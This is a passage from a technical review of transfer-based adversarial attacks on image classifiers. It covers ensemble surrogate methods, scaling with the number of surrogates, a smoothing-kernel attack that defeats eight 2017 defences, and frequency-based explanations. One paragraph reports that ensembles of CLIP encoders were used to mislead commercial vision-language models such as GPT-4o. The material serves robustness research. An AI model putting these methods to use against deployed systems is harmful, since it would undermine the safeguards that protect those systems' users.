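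Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed this cancellation in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked up to 30 surrogates with the momentum method (MI-FGSM) and found that the combined gradient after ten steps shrank towards zero as they added models. They concluded that the attack eventually stalls. MI-FGSM rescales the gradient and then uses only the signs of the running total, so a short gradient should not be a problem in itself. More likely, the attack stalls because, once most of the gradient has cancelled, those signs depend on small leftovers that may mean little for any of the models.

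The later methods try to deal with disagreement, with domination by one model, or with both.

### Changing how the gradients are combined

The stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE) borrows a technique from model training. At the current image x_t, the attacker computes the average gradient ḡ(x_t) over all surrogates. The attacker then takes several trial steps on a temporary copy x̃, using one randomly chosen surrogate k each time, with the corrected gradient

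$$\tilde g=\nabla J_k(\tilde x)-\big(\nabla J_k(x_t)-\bar g(x_t)\big).$$

The bracketed term is how far surrogate k's gradient differed from the average at the starting point. Subtracting it removes much of that model's bias, provided the copy has not moved far. On the first trial step, x̃ equals x_t, so the result is exactly the average gradient, whichever surrogate the attacker drew. After the trial steps, the real image moves in the direction accumulated over them.

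AdaEA adjusts the weights w_k during the attack according to how much each surrogate contributes. It also filters the combined gradient to reduce the parts on which the models disagree. Filtering makes the steps steadier, but it can discard information that only some surrogates provide. SMER instead updates the image on one surrogate at a time, so that differences between the surrogates influence the search, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the ensemble weights.

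The common weakness attack (CWA) looks for a different kind of image altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, report that adversarial examples transfer better when they lie in a flat region of the loss and close to a local optimum of every surrogate. In a targeted attack, which minimises the loss for a chosen label, both properties appear in the approximate objective

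$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_k(x_k^*)+\tfrac12\,(x-x_k^*)^{\top}H_k\,(x-x_k^*)\Big].$$

Here x_k* is the local optimum of surrogate k nearest to the image x, and the matrix H_k describes how sharply the loss curves there. There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at an optimum. The second term is small if the loss curves gently or if x lies near x_k*. CWA encourages gentle curvature with sharpness-aware minimisation, another technique from model training. It also favours steps where the surrogates' gradients point in similar directions, to bring the optima closer together.

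Flatness can be hard to judge from nearby points. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes regions where the gradient looks stable around the image but the loss changes sharply a little further away. They argue that an attack that ends up in such a region can still overfit its surrogate.

### Making many models from a few

An attacker can also build an ensemble from variants of a single network instead of finding or training many separate ones. Ghost Networks creates these variants without further training by randomly switching off parts of the surrogate (dropout) and perturbing its skip connections, the paths that carry a signal past some of the layers. Each random draw gives a slightly different network, but the variants all come from the same trained weights, so they probably share many of the original network's errors.

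Large geometric vicinity (LGV) trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, so its weights move around a wide region instead of settling at one point. The attacker saves several versions of the model during this training, and the attack uses them one after another in random order.

MBA, short for "More Bayesian Attack", treats the surrogate's weights as uncertain. One round of fine-tuning produces a probability distribution over plausible weights. The attacker draws several models from this distribution and raises their average loss. LGV and MBA both change the surrogates themselves, so if they transfer better than equal weighting, that is weak evidence that equal weights are a poor choice.

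### Surrogates with different architectures

Gradients disagree most when the surrogates have very different designs, as convolutional networks and vision transformers do. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, traced part of this disagreement to the networks' reliance on different areas of the picture. In 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they used noise to cover the areas most important to a ResNet-18. The accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, while that of transformers fell by less than 10%.

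The NAMEA attack computes two gradients at each step. For the first, it takes an ordinary attack step on each of a set of randomly chosen surrogates in turn. For the second, it uses Grad-CAM, a method that maps which areas of an image support a network's label, and replaces those areas with noise before computing the gradient. The remaining areas tend to have little effect on that surrogate's label but may affect the label from a network of another design. NAMEA also rescales the second gradient inside the networks, strengthening the middle layers of convolutional networks and weakening the smallest parts of the gradient in transformers. It then removes the second gradient's values in the area that was important to the last surrogate's label and adds the two gradients.

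Without momentum, equal weighting fooled nine transformers 20.3% of the time on average and eight convolutional networks 27.6% of the time. NAMEA raised these figures to 46.7% and 51.0%. The best of the other multi-architecture attacks above, SMER on transformers and AdaEA on convolutional networks, reached 32.6% and 41.6%. NAMEA runs through its surrogates twice in each step and needs extra work to find the important areas, so a comparison with the same number of steps gives it more computation than equal weighting.

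### Is equal weighting really worse?

Wang and colleagues compared eight ensemble attacks in February 2026. They report that every attack used the same four convolutional surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). They concluded that equal-weight averaging is "suboptimal" and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform it.

The published averages cover 13 models, including the four surrogates, which nearly every attack fools almost all the time. The table below shows mean success rates in percent, calculated from the published results, with the surrogates separated from the other nine models.

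| Attack | Four surrogates | Four transformers | Five defended models | All nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 99.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| SVRE | 99.6 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| AdaEA | 99.6 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| SMER | 96.0 | 55.3 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| CWA | 96.8 | 39.7 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| Ghost Networks | 74.7 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 30.1 |
| LGV | 91.3 | 44.6 | 44.1 | 44.4 |
| MBA | 98.9 | 71.0 | 56.6 | 63.0 |

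These results do not support the conclusion about weights. Of the four methods that Wang and colleagues name, only AdaEA beat equal weighting on the nine other victims, by an average of 0.4 points. SVRE and SMER did slightly worse than equal weighting, and CWA did nine points worse. Most of AdaEA's gain came from one defence, the denoiser HGD, where it scored 66.3% and equal weighting scored 63.0%.

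MBA is the exception, with a lead of nearly 11 points, but it is unclear which surrogates it used. According to the table's caption, all the attacks used the four networks at once. Yet Ghost Networks fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images and Inception-v3 on only 51.6%, which looks much more like an attack on ResNet-50 alone. Wang and colleagues describe MBA, too, as sampling variants of "the surrogate model", in the singular. MBA fooled all four networks at least 96.5% of the time, which fits an attack on all four but could also come from very good transfer from one. Either way, MBA fine-tunes its models and equal weighting does not, so MBA's lead can't show whether the weights matter.

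The other methods have done better under different conditions. AdaEA and SMER clearly beat equal weighting in the experiments of Zou and colleagues, whose surrogates included both transformers and convolutional networks. Adjusting the weights plausibly helps more with this mix than with convolutional networks alone, because the gradients differ more. Momentum also accounts for some of the difference in results. On transformers, AdaEA's lead over equal weighting was 10.5 points without momentum and 5.0 points with it, while SMER's lead fell less, from 12.3 to 9.1 points. The 2026 benchmark used momentum for most of its ensemble attacks, which would leave less room for AdaEA to improve on the baseline.

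CWA's results depend even more on the setting. Zou and colleagues found that CWA without momentum raised success on transformers by 10.2 points but lowered it on convolutional networks by 6.3. Adding momentum shrank the gain on transformers to one point. Liu and colleagues (2024) got better results from CWA in targeted attacks with many surrogates, 40 steps and a smaller budget of 8. They also found that combining CWA with random changes to the image's frequencies worked better than combining it with momentum on all three victims they compared.

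In the benchmark, CWA ran with only four surrogates and ten steps. It fooled ResNet-50, one of those surrogates, on 87.1% of images, compared with 99.4% for equal weighting, so ten steps may have been too few for it to converge. Equal weighting still seems a reasonable default for a short untargeted attack on a few convolutional networks.

### How many surrogates are worth attacking?

Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 64 public networks and attacked random subsets of them, doubling the size of the subset from one model to 64. They used 100 images from the 2017 competition and five target labels, and tested the results on seven networks outside the collection. For T surrogates, the success rate roughly followed

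$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C,$$

where α and C are constants fitted to the results. Under this rule, going from 32 surrogates to 64 adds as much as going from one to two. Each further gain of the same size therefore costs twice as many models as the last. The rule cannot hold indefinitely either, since a success rate stops at 100%. For untargeted attacks, they had to reduce the budget to 2 to see the pattern at all, because with larger budgets the attack quickly reached that ceiling. The number of surrogates thus matters most when the attack is hard, as it is for targeted attacks and well-defended victims.

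With only a few surrogates, the success rate also varied a lot depending on which models were randomly drawn. MI-FGSM's success rate rose with the number of surrogates too, despite the cancelling gradients, but it stayed below those of SVRE and CWA.

The pattern also held for six defended models, although all the surrogates were undefended. Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the classifiers with up to 12 CLIP image encoders, which are networks trained to match pictures with text. Success against commercial language models that accept images rose in much the same way. With all 12 encoders and a budget of 16, GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned the target object for 52% to 99% of the images, depending on the object.

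*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) also reports higher success with 20 surrogate models than with 10 or 4. However, its attacker queries the victim model during the attack, so its success rates are not comparable with those of a pure transfer attack.

### Surrogates as a training sample

These results resemble the effect of training a classifier on more data. The attacker adjusts an image to fool a sample of surrogate models, much as training adjusts a classifier's weights to fit a sample of pictures. The attacker hopes the image will also fool models outside the ensemble.

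Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, develop this comparison mathematically. Let L_P(x) be the average loss of image x over all the models that might be the victim, and L_E(x) its average loss over the N surrogates. The attacker can only maximise L_E, and obtains an image x. The image x* that maximises L_P within the same budget would transfer best. The transferability error is the shortfall, L_P(x*) − L_P(x), which splits into three parts:

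$$\big[L_P(x^*)-L_E(x^*)\big]+\big[L_E(x^*)-L_E(x)\big]+\big[L_E(x)-L_P(x)\big].$$

The middle part cannot be positive, because x already has the highest possible loss on the surrogates. The other two are differences between the surrogates and the wider population for the same image. The error is therefore at most twice the largest such difference:

$$L_P(x^*)-L_P(x)\le 2\sup_{x'}\big|L_P(x')-L_E(x')\big|.$$

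If the surrogates represent the possible victims well, an image that works on them cannot be far from the best one available.

Yao and colleagues derive a second bound to find out how fast the difference shrinks. It has two terms. The first measures how flexible the surrogates are. For simple fully connected networks, this term grows with the size of their weights and falls at least as fast as 1/√N. The second term also contains a factor of 1/√N, but it increases when the surrogates depend on each other, as they do when they share training data. It may not shrink at all if every new model adds enough dependence. Adding near-copies of the same network may therefore help little, which is consistent with the poor results of Ghost Networks in the benchmark.

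They also split the expected loss into two parts. For a squared-error loss, the average over models f equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\big].$$

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity, and conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. The equation is correct, but a higher loss does not always mean a higher success rate. Suppose the correct output is 1 and any negative output counts as an error. If every model outputs −0.2, the loss is 1.44 and the image fools all of them. If half output −1 and half output 1, the loss rises to 2 because of the variance, but the image fools only half of them.

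Diversity in this sense also made little difference in experiments by Yao and colleagues. They trained 54 small networks on each of three datasets of small images and attacked up to 18 at a time, with a ResNet-18 as the victim. Success rose as they added surrogates, but the variance was only about a tenth of the loss when they followed the attacks step by step, and about a hundredth of the vulnerability in some tests with growing ensembles. Nearly all of the increase in loss came from images that fooled the models more strongly on average.

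## What happened when the two were combined against eight defences?

By 2018, researchers with white-box access could break most published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that many defences worked by gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the model's errors. Gradient masking alone should not stop a transfer attack, because the attacker computes gradients on other networks. Some defences nevertheless seemed to withstand transferred images. Dong and colleagues (2019) attacked eight of them with perturbations made on undefended networks.

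The combined attacks used four surrogates, all trained in the ordinary way: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. They averaged the surrogates' logits with equal weights and smoothed the gradient with a 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel. The attacks were also run without the kernel and on each surrogate alone, to see what the kernel and the ensemble each added.

The attack used no gradients, parameters or outputs from the defences. These conditions were stricter than those of the 2017 competition, where several of the same researchers won both attack tracks. According to Kurakin and colleagues, four of the eight surrogates in the winning untargeted entry were adversarially trained, and three of those four are among the defences attacked here.

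Dong and colleagues had chosen the kernel by its success against the same defences, so the final success rates may be too high. The excess is probably small, because success had levelled off at the kernel size they chose.

### Training on other networks' mistakes

Three of the eight defences are models from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017). Two are versions of Inception-v3 and the third is an Inception-ResNet-v2.

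In standard adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples computed with its own gradients. If the examples come from a single-step attack, the network can reduce its training loss either by becoming robust or by distorting the loss near each image so that its gradient leads to weak examples. Tramèr and colleagues found this distortion in an adversarially trained Inception-v3. The network misclassified 26.6% of images when the single-step attack used its own gradients, but 36.3% when the attack used the gradients of an ordinary Inception-v4.

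A network cannot distort the gradients of a different network. Tramèr and colleagues therefore generated some of the adversarial examples with fixed, pre-trained networks, switching at random between these and the network in training. These networks are the "ensemble" in the method's name.

The defence seemed to work well against transfer attacks. The defended Inception-ResNet-v2 misclassified 20.2% of clean ImageNet pictures and 27.0% under the worst of 20 transfer attacks, whereas the undefended model's error rose from 19.6% to 44.4%. Attacking three surrogates at once did no better than attacking them individually. Tramèr and colleagues also derived a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, but it assumes that those attacks are not "much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported a transfer attack that damaged this defence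 before the translation-invariant method appeared.

### Cleaning the image first

The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) won the competition's defence track. It is a purifier, a network placed before the classifier to remove perturbations. Three of the four researchers who developed the translation-invariant attack had helped design HGD.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a denoiser to bring each pixel close to its original value. It removed much of the perturbation, but the classifier's layers amplified what was left until the label was often still wrong. They then trained the denoiser to match the classifier's response instead:

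$$L=\big\|f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)\big\|_1 ,$$

where x is the clean image, x̂ the denoised one and f_l the output of a late layer of the classifier. On images transferred from Inception-v4 with a budget of 16, an unprotected Inception-v3 was right 41.0% of the time. The pixel denoiser raised this to 55.7%, and a version of HGD raised it to 72.2%, not far below the 76.2% it reached on clean pictures. HGD's output actually contained more pixel noise than its input, so it partly works by adding changes that help the classifier.

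The competition entry averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two of the four were networks from Tramèr and colleagues.

The second-placed entry, random resizing and padding (R&P), transforms each image much as DIM does, sometimes flips it as well, and averages the predictions over 30 such versions. Its designers expected an iterative attack to overfit to the exact scale and position of the image. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) tested this by padding images from 330 to 331 pixels a side, which allows only four placements. Iterative adversarial examples made for one placement were much less effective on the others. R&P used the Inception-ResNet-v2 classifier from Tramèr and colleagues.

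Two more defences come from Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. The first compresses the image as a JPEG at quality 75 out of 100 and decompresses it, to remove small variations in pixel values. The second, total variance minimisation (TVM), discards a random half of the pixel values and reconstructs the image from the rest. If the mask M is 1 where a value is kept and 0 elsewhere, TVM looks for the image z that minimises

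$$\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The first term keeps z close to the remaining values of the input x. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises fine detail.

Guo and colleagues reported that their best defences, which included TVM but not JPEG, stopped 90% of strong black-box attacks. They also failed to break their own defences with white-box attacks, which they attributed to the defences' randomness at test time.

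The last defence is Anil Thomas's entry, which came third in the competition with a score of 91.5%. Dong and colleagues identify it only by its rank and a link to its code. Thomas may have built on the same networks as the others, since Tramèr and colleagues report that most of the top final-round submissions used their released model.

These competition scores are averages over many attacks, some of them weak, and over budgets from 4 to 16. HGD averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% against the attack that worked best against it. In their worst cases, R&P fell to 25.2% and Thomas's entry to 26.7%.

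### What each ingredient added

The table gives mean success rates in percent over the eight defences, calculated from Dong and colleagues' published results. With DIM and TI-DIM, Inception-v3 was the weakest single surrogate and Inception-ResNet-v2 was the strongest.

| Attack | Inception-v3 alone | Inception-ResNet-v2 alone | All four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8 | 15.1 | 21.4 |
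| TI-FGSM | 24.8 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| TI-MI-FGSM | 29.5 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| DIM | 19.7 | 37.3 | 61.9 |
| TI-DIM | 41.1 | 60.6 | 82.0 |

The ensemble's advantage over the kernel depends on which single model the attacker starts with. With DIM on Inception-v3, the kernel raises success from 20% to 41%, and the ensemble raises it from 20% to 62%, about twice the gain. With DIM on Inception-ResNet-v2, the kernel raises it from 37% to 61% and the ensemble to 62%, almost the same gain. The gap is larger for Inception-v3 partly because the ensemble adds better surrogates.

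Without queries, the attacker cannot check which surrogate works best against the victim, so a fairer baseline is the average of the four single-surrogate attacks, which is 29% for DIM and 49% for TI-DIM. Against this baseline, the ensemble adds 33 points and the kernel adds 21. The kernel's effect is consistent, adding between 19 and 23 points to DIM on each of the four surrogates and 20 points on the ensemble. It requires almost no extra computation, whereas attacking four networks takes roughly four times as much as attacking one.

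Combining the kernel and the ensemble gave nearly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they address mostly different obstacles to transfer. On the strongest surrogate, the separate gains sum to 48 points, and the combined gain was 45.

Momentum and diverse inputs also matter. Extra surrogates helped the single-step attack only a little. TI-FGSM reached 36.0% on all four, compared with 31.3% on Inception-ResNet-v2 alone. With ten steps and momentum, the same change raised the figure from 48.7% to 72.8%. This would make sense if the ensemble mainly reduces overfitting, since repeated steps overfit a surrogate more than a single step does.

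### Uneven gains

The average hides large differences between the defences. The following success rates, in percent, are for attacks on all four surrogates.

| Defence | DIM | TI-DIM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, two pre-trained sources | 66.0 | 84.8 | 18.8 |
| Inception-v3, three pre-trained sources | 63.3 | 82.7 | 19.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, two pre-trained sources | 45.9 | 78.0 | 32.1 |
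| HGD | 57.7 | 82.6 | 24.9 |
| R&P | 51.7 | 81.4 | 29.7 |
| JPEG | 82.5 | 83.4 | 0.9 |
| TVM | 64.1 | 79.8 | 15.7 |
| Third-ranked entry | 63.7 | 83.1 | 19.4 |

Adding the kernel raised the attack's success rates against the eight defences from between 46% and 83% to between 78% and 85%, leaving every defence roughly as vulnerable as the weakest.

HGD's training may partly explain why smoothed perturbations fooled it more often. Liao and colleagues trained their denoisers on perturbations from FGSM and iterative attacks, mostly iterative ones for the competition version, and none of these used a smoothing kernel. When Dong and colleagues ran plain FGSM on the four surrogates, it fooled HGD on only 4.9% of images, the lowest rate for any of the eight defences. TI-FGSM fooled it on 29.9%. HGD had probably learned to remove the fine-grained noise in its training data and was less able to remove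 smooth patches. But the kernel helped even more against the defended Inception-ResNet-v2, which has no denoiser, so HGD's training can't be the whole explanation.

The small gain against JPEG is harder to explain. Adding the kernel fooled it on only nine more images out of 1,000. DIM had already fooled it on 82.5% of images, which left little room for improvement, but JPEG also showed the smallest gain with every single surrogate. With Inception-v3, the success rate against it rose only from 30.7% to 37.0%.

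On the full ensemble, JPEG and TVM showed the two smallest gains from smoothing, although they might have been expected to show the largest because both remove fine variation. In the five-pixel example from the section on the kernel, the unsmoothed perturbation alternates between +16 and −16, giving a total variation of 4 × 32 = 128. The smoothed one changes sign only once, giving 32, so TVM penalises it much less.

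The classifiers used with the transformations may explain the difference. Dong and colleagues do not name the ones they used with JPEG and TVM. If these were undefended networks, the small gains would fit the other results, in which the kernel helped much less consistently against undefended networks than against defended ones.

R&P's randomness may do little to protect against transferred attacks. In the competition, R&P scored 92.4%, while its underlying network alone scored 77.3%. In the 2019 experiment, R&P did no better than that network. MI-FGSM on the four surrogates fooled each on 32.8% of images, and TI-DIM fooled R&P slightly more often than it fooled the network. R&P probably had an advantage in the competition because Tramèr and colleagues had released the network during it, so other teams could attack the network directly. Random resizing would disrupt those attacks but add little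 protection against images made using other networks.

At least five of the eight defences are, or contain, networks from Tramèr and colleagues, so the eight are not independent tests. If those networks share a weakness, it enters the average several times.

### How much the 82% means

Errors on unaltered images explain little of the result for at least one defence. Tramèr and colleagues report that their Inception-ResNet-v2 correctly classified 97.9% of the unaltered images in the competition's first development round, which used the same set of 1,000 images. So at most about two percentage points of the attack's 78% success rate against it come from images it already misclassified. The share could be larger for TVM, which every attack in the 2019 paper fooled at least 15.7% of the time.

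The budget of 16 is large, and Dong and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a smaller limit per value. Their appendix reports a version that instead limits the overall size of the perturbation, to a root-mean-square change of 10 per pixel value. Under that limit, TI-DIM on the four surrogates averaged a 62% success rate over the eight defences, and DIM averaged 50%. The kernel therefore added 12 points, compared with 20 under the per-value limit, and it slightly lowered the success rate against JPEG. The drop from 82% to 62% only roughly indicates how much the attack depends on the budget, because the two kinds of limit restrict different things.

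All these attacks are untargeted, so the results give little evidence about whether an attacker could choose which wrong label the classifier gives. It is also unclear whether smoothing would help with that. Two years before the translation-invariant method, *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack*, which documents a competition entry, described smoothing the gradient to encourage transfer. It reports that smoothing sometimes made the targeted attack less accurate and that the amount of smoothing needed careful tuning.

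The victims also resemble the surrogates. All the classifiers that can be identified are convolutional networks, and several have the same architecture as one of the surrogates. But sharing an architecture was not enough to make a surrogate effective. With TI-DIM, the ordinary Inception-v3 was the weakest of the four surrogates against the two defended versions of Inception-v3. Tramèr and colleagues had included adversarial examples from an ordinary Inception-v3 in the training data for both, which may have partly protected them from that surrogate. The experiment included no victim of a very different design, so it cannot show how far the attack's success depends on the similarity between victims and surrogates.

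The defences gave some protection against a weaker attacker. With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, DIM fooled an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 on 67.8% of images and the defended version on 13.0%. Adding the smoothing kernel raised the rate against the defended version to only 37.4%. The attacker had to combine smoothing with several surrogates to remove most of the protection.

Dong and colleagues concluded that "current defenses are far from real security". That was a reasonable conclusion about these eight, which date from 2017 and mostly rely on preprocessing or on training with single-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had avoided training on stronger, multi-step attacks because of the computation required at ImageNet's scale. None of the defences whose training is documented here used the multi-step adversarial training that later became standard.

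## Why do these perturbations carry over to models that were never attacked?

An attacker who computes a perturbation on four ordinary networks knows nothing about the defended network that later receives the image. If the perturbation also fools that network, the networks must share a weakness. Dong and colleagues (2019) looked for it in the image regions each network uses. Other researchers have pointed to the perturbation's spatial frequency, to features that networks learn from similar data, and to the shape of the loss around the perturbed image.

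### Regions of the image

Dong and colleagues observed that defended networks use different parts of an image from ordinary ones. They attribute this either to the defences' training data or to the way some defences transform the image before classifying it. Optimising the perturbation over shifted copies of the image is meant to make it depend less on the regions the surrogate model uses.

Dong and colleagues' evidence is a set of class activation maps, which highlight the areas of a picture that support each network's label. The maps of three ordinary networks look alike, but those of four defended models look different. They did not measure how much the maps overlap or check whether perturbations transfer worse on pictures where the maps overlap less, so the maps do not show that this difference affects transfer.

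If regions explain the kernel's effect, the kernel should help most when the surrogate and the victim use different parts of the image. The results fit this, since the kernel helped consistently against defended models and unevenly against ordinary ones. But the frequency explanation below predicts the same pattern. A more direct test would be to cover the surrogate's important regions with noise and measure how much accuracy a defended model loses, as Zou and colleagues did when they compared convolutional networks with transformers.

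The small size of the shifts is also a problem for this explanation. Seven pixels is about 2% of the width of a 299-pixel image. If the surrogate recognises a dog by its head and the defence recognises it by its legs, a shift that small will not bring the two regions together.

An ordinary perturbation extends beyond the image regions the surrogate relies on, because the sign function moves nearly every pixel by the full step. Outside those regions, the signs probably follow weak and noisy gradients. Blurring the gradient lets strong values determine the signs of weaker ones up to seven pixels away. This could extend the useful part of the perturbation slightly past the edges of the regions, but it would not make the perturbation independent of them.

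### Low spatial frequencies

Any pattern of pixel values is a sum of waves. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image, so fine noise consists largely of high frequencies and broad patches of low ones. The smoothing kernel is a low-pass filter. With σ ≈ 2.33, the narrower of the two possible widths, it keeps about 89% of the strength of a wave that repeats every 30 pixels and about 19% of one that repeats every eight. The sign function then sharpens the edges of the patches, which restores some high frequencies.

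If low frequencies matter most, other ways of restricting a perturbation to them should also improve transfer, even if the attacker never considers a shifted image. Smoothing had already worked before the translation-invariant method. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) note in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that the winning attack in a 2018 competition applied a Gaussian filter to the gradient during its iterations.

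Also in 2018, Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, built smoothness into the attacker's objective. To the loss they added the term

$$\eta\sum_i\big|(w*\delta)_i\big| ,$$

where δ is the perturbation, w averages each value with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 square, and η sets the weight of the term. One-pixel stripes that alternate between +16 and −16 have local averages of only about 5 in size, because neighbouring stripes mostly cancel. A uniform patch of +16 has local averages of 16. An attacker who maximises this sum therefore favours smooth patches.

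With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Zhou and colleagues found that a smoothness term made the attack more effective against all four adversarially trained networks they tested, but slightly less effective against the ordinary Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. They had reasoned that convolutional filters smooth away high-frequency perturbations layer by layer, but that should make smoothness useful against any convolutional network. The advantage seems to depend on something that adversarial training changes.

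Sharma and colleagues tested frequency more directly. They used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a grid of wave strengths, to restrict a momentum attack to a chosen set of waves. In one setting, they kept a 128 by 128 block out of 299 by 299, or about 18% of the components. They compared the lowest frequencies with the same number of middle, highest and randomly selected ones. If a smaller search space alone improved the attack, all four restrictions should have helped.

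The low-frequency attack always did better than the other three. It also transferred to defended models much better than the unrestricted attack did. These models included the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 from Tramèr and colleagues, both alone and behind the preprocessing steps of the competition's four best defences. When Sharma and colleagues computed low-frequency perturbations on that network itself, adding the winning denoiser, HGD, did not lower the success rate. However, restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not improve transfer between ordinary networks.

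These experiments involved no shifting, so they show that an attacker can get a large gain from low frequencies alone, but not that low frequencies account for all of the kernel's gain. The two restrictions differ in strength, because the 128 by 128 block keeps waves that repeat as often as every 4.7 pixels, most of which the translation-invariant kernel would remove.

Restricting the frequencies also failed to produce targeted transfer to defended models, even with a perturbation budget of 32. It also weakened the attack on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels a side. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, perturbations from a similar network succeeded on 38.1% of images without the restriction and 28.8% when limited to a 16 by 16 block. Sharma and colleagues think such small images do not contain a wide enough range of frequencies for the restriction to help.

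Part of the attack's success on ImageNet may come from how the budget measures the size of a perturbation. A broad patch and fine noise count as equally large if each changes every value by 16. Low-frequency perturbations at ε = 16 are visible, although people can still recognise the pictures.

### What adversarial training changes

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation for the difference between ordinary and defended models. They added waves of the same overall size to test images, one at a time, and measured each network's error rate. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. An adversarially trained network was far more robust to high frequencies but less robust than the ordinary one to the lowest. With noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies,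 the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

They then attacked both networks with many small gradient steps. The perturbations for the ordinary network were spread evenly across frequencies, while those for the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low ones. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports a similar difference on ImageNet, where attacks on an adversarially trained model changed the low frequencies more than attacks on an ordinary model did.

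A possible explanation for why smoothing helps so much more against defended models is that these models have learned to ignore high frequencies. An ordinary attack uses part of its perturbation budget on those frequencies, and smoothing shifts more of the budget to frequencies that still affect the defended model. Undefended models are sensitive to high frequencies too, so smoothing helps less against them.

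The comparison is imperfect because the CIFAR-10 experiment used a different kind of adversarial training from the 2019 defences, which were trained mostly on single-step attacks. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is intrinsically difficult to achieve or whether adversarial training just produces too few smooth examples. If it produces too few, a defender could improve robustness by training on smooth perturbations.

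### The filtering dilemma

Smooth perturbations are hard to filter out before they reach the classifier because pictures also have most of their content at low frequencies. A light filter removes only fine noise, and a filter strong enough to remove the smooth patches also removes shapes and shading that the classifier needs.

Yin and colleagues placed a low-pass filter in front of a network and trained the two together, but the network still lost accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, a filter that kept waves repeating up to 22 times across the picture lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 70.8%. On CIFAR-10, a similar filter lowered it from 96.3% to 92.4%.

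Although the ImageNet filter lowers accuracy, it would leave much of a smoothed perturbation intact. A wave that repeats 22 times across a 299-pixel image is nearly 14 pixels long. The translation-invariant kernel, at its narrower width, keeps over half the strength of such a wave and more of any longer one. The defender would have to filter much more heavily to remove these waves. When Yin and colleagues filtered pictures down to what they call "simple globs of color", their ImageNet network was still right more than 30% of the time, which is surprisingly high for such poor pictures but far below 76.2%.

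Filtering also makes the classifier depend more on the frequencies that remain. The same ImageNet filter raised accuracy on pictures with a frosted-glass blur from 41.9% to 60.0%, but lowered it on pictures with added fog, a mostly low-frequency disturbance, from 57.2% to 40.3%. A defender who filters out high frequencies may therefore make the network more sensitive to smooth perturbations. Severely filtering out low frequencies instead also reduced accuracy, to a little over 50%.

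Training on low-frequency noise is a possible alternative, but a simple version failed. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise that had the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, so matching the frequencies of a disturbance was not enough to make the network robust to it. A smooth adversarial perturbation also has a particular pattern, which random noise of the same frequencies would not reproduce.

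### Features that models share

One possible reason a perturbation computed on one network fools another is that networks trained on similar pictures learn similar patterns, including patterns people do not notice. An attack that changes such a pattern would mislead every network that uses it. This would explain why perturbations transfer between networks, whereas frequency only describes which perturbations fool defended models.

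Yin and colleagues showed that patterns of this kind exist. They filtered ImageNet pictures so severely that only high-frequency detail remained, which is nearly invisible to people, and the trained network still classified over half the pictures correctly. They connect this to *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (2019), which found that some imperceptibly perturbed images contain features that help networks generalise to new pictures. Neither result by itself shows that separately trained networks use the same features, though it would be surprising if they never did.

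Shared features should make the networks' gradients point in somewhat similar directions. Liu and colleagues (2016) measured angles of nearly 90 degrees between gradients, but even a small departure from 90 degrees can matter in a space with 268,203 dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in that space is typically about 0.002, while two gradients at 87 degrees have a cosine of about 0.05, roughly 26 times as large. For a small step of fixed length along the surrogate's gradient, the rise in the victim's loss is proportional to this cosine. Weak alignment can therefore raise the victim's loss substantially when the attacker changes hundreds of thousands of values at once.

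A simple model shows why attacking several networks helps. Suppose the gradient of each network k is

$$g_k=s+r_k ,$$

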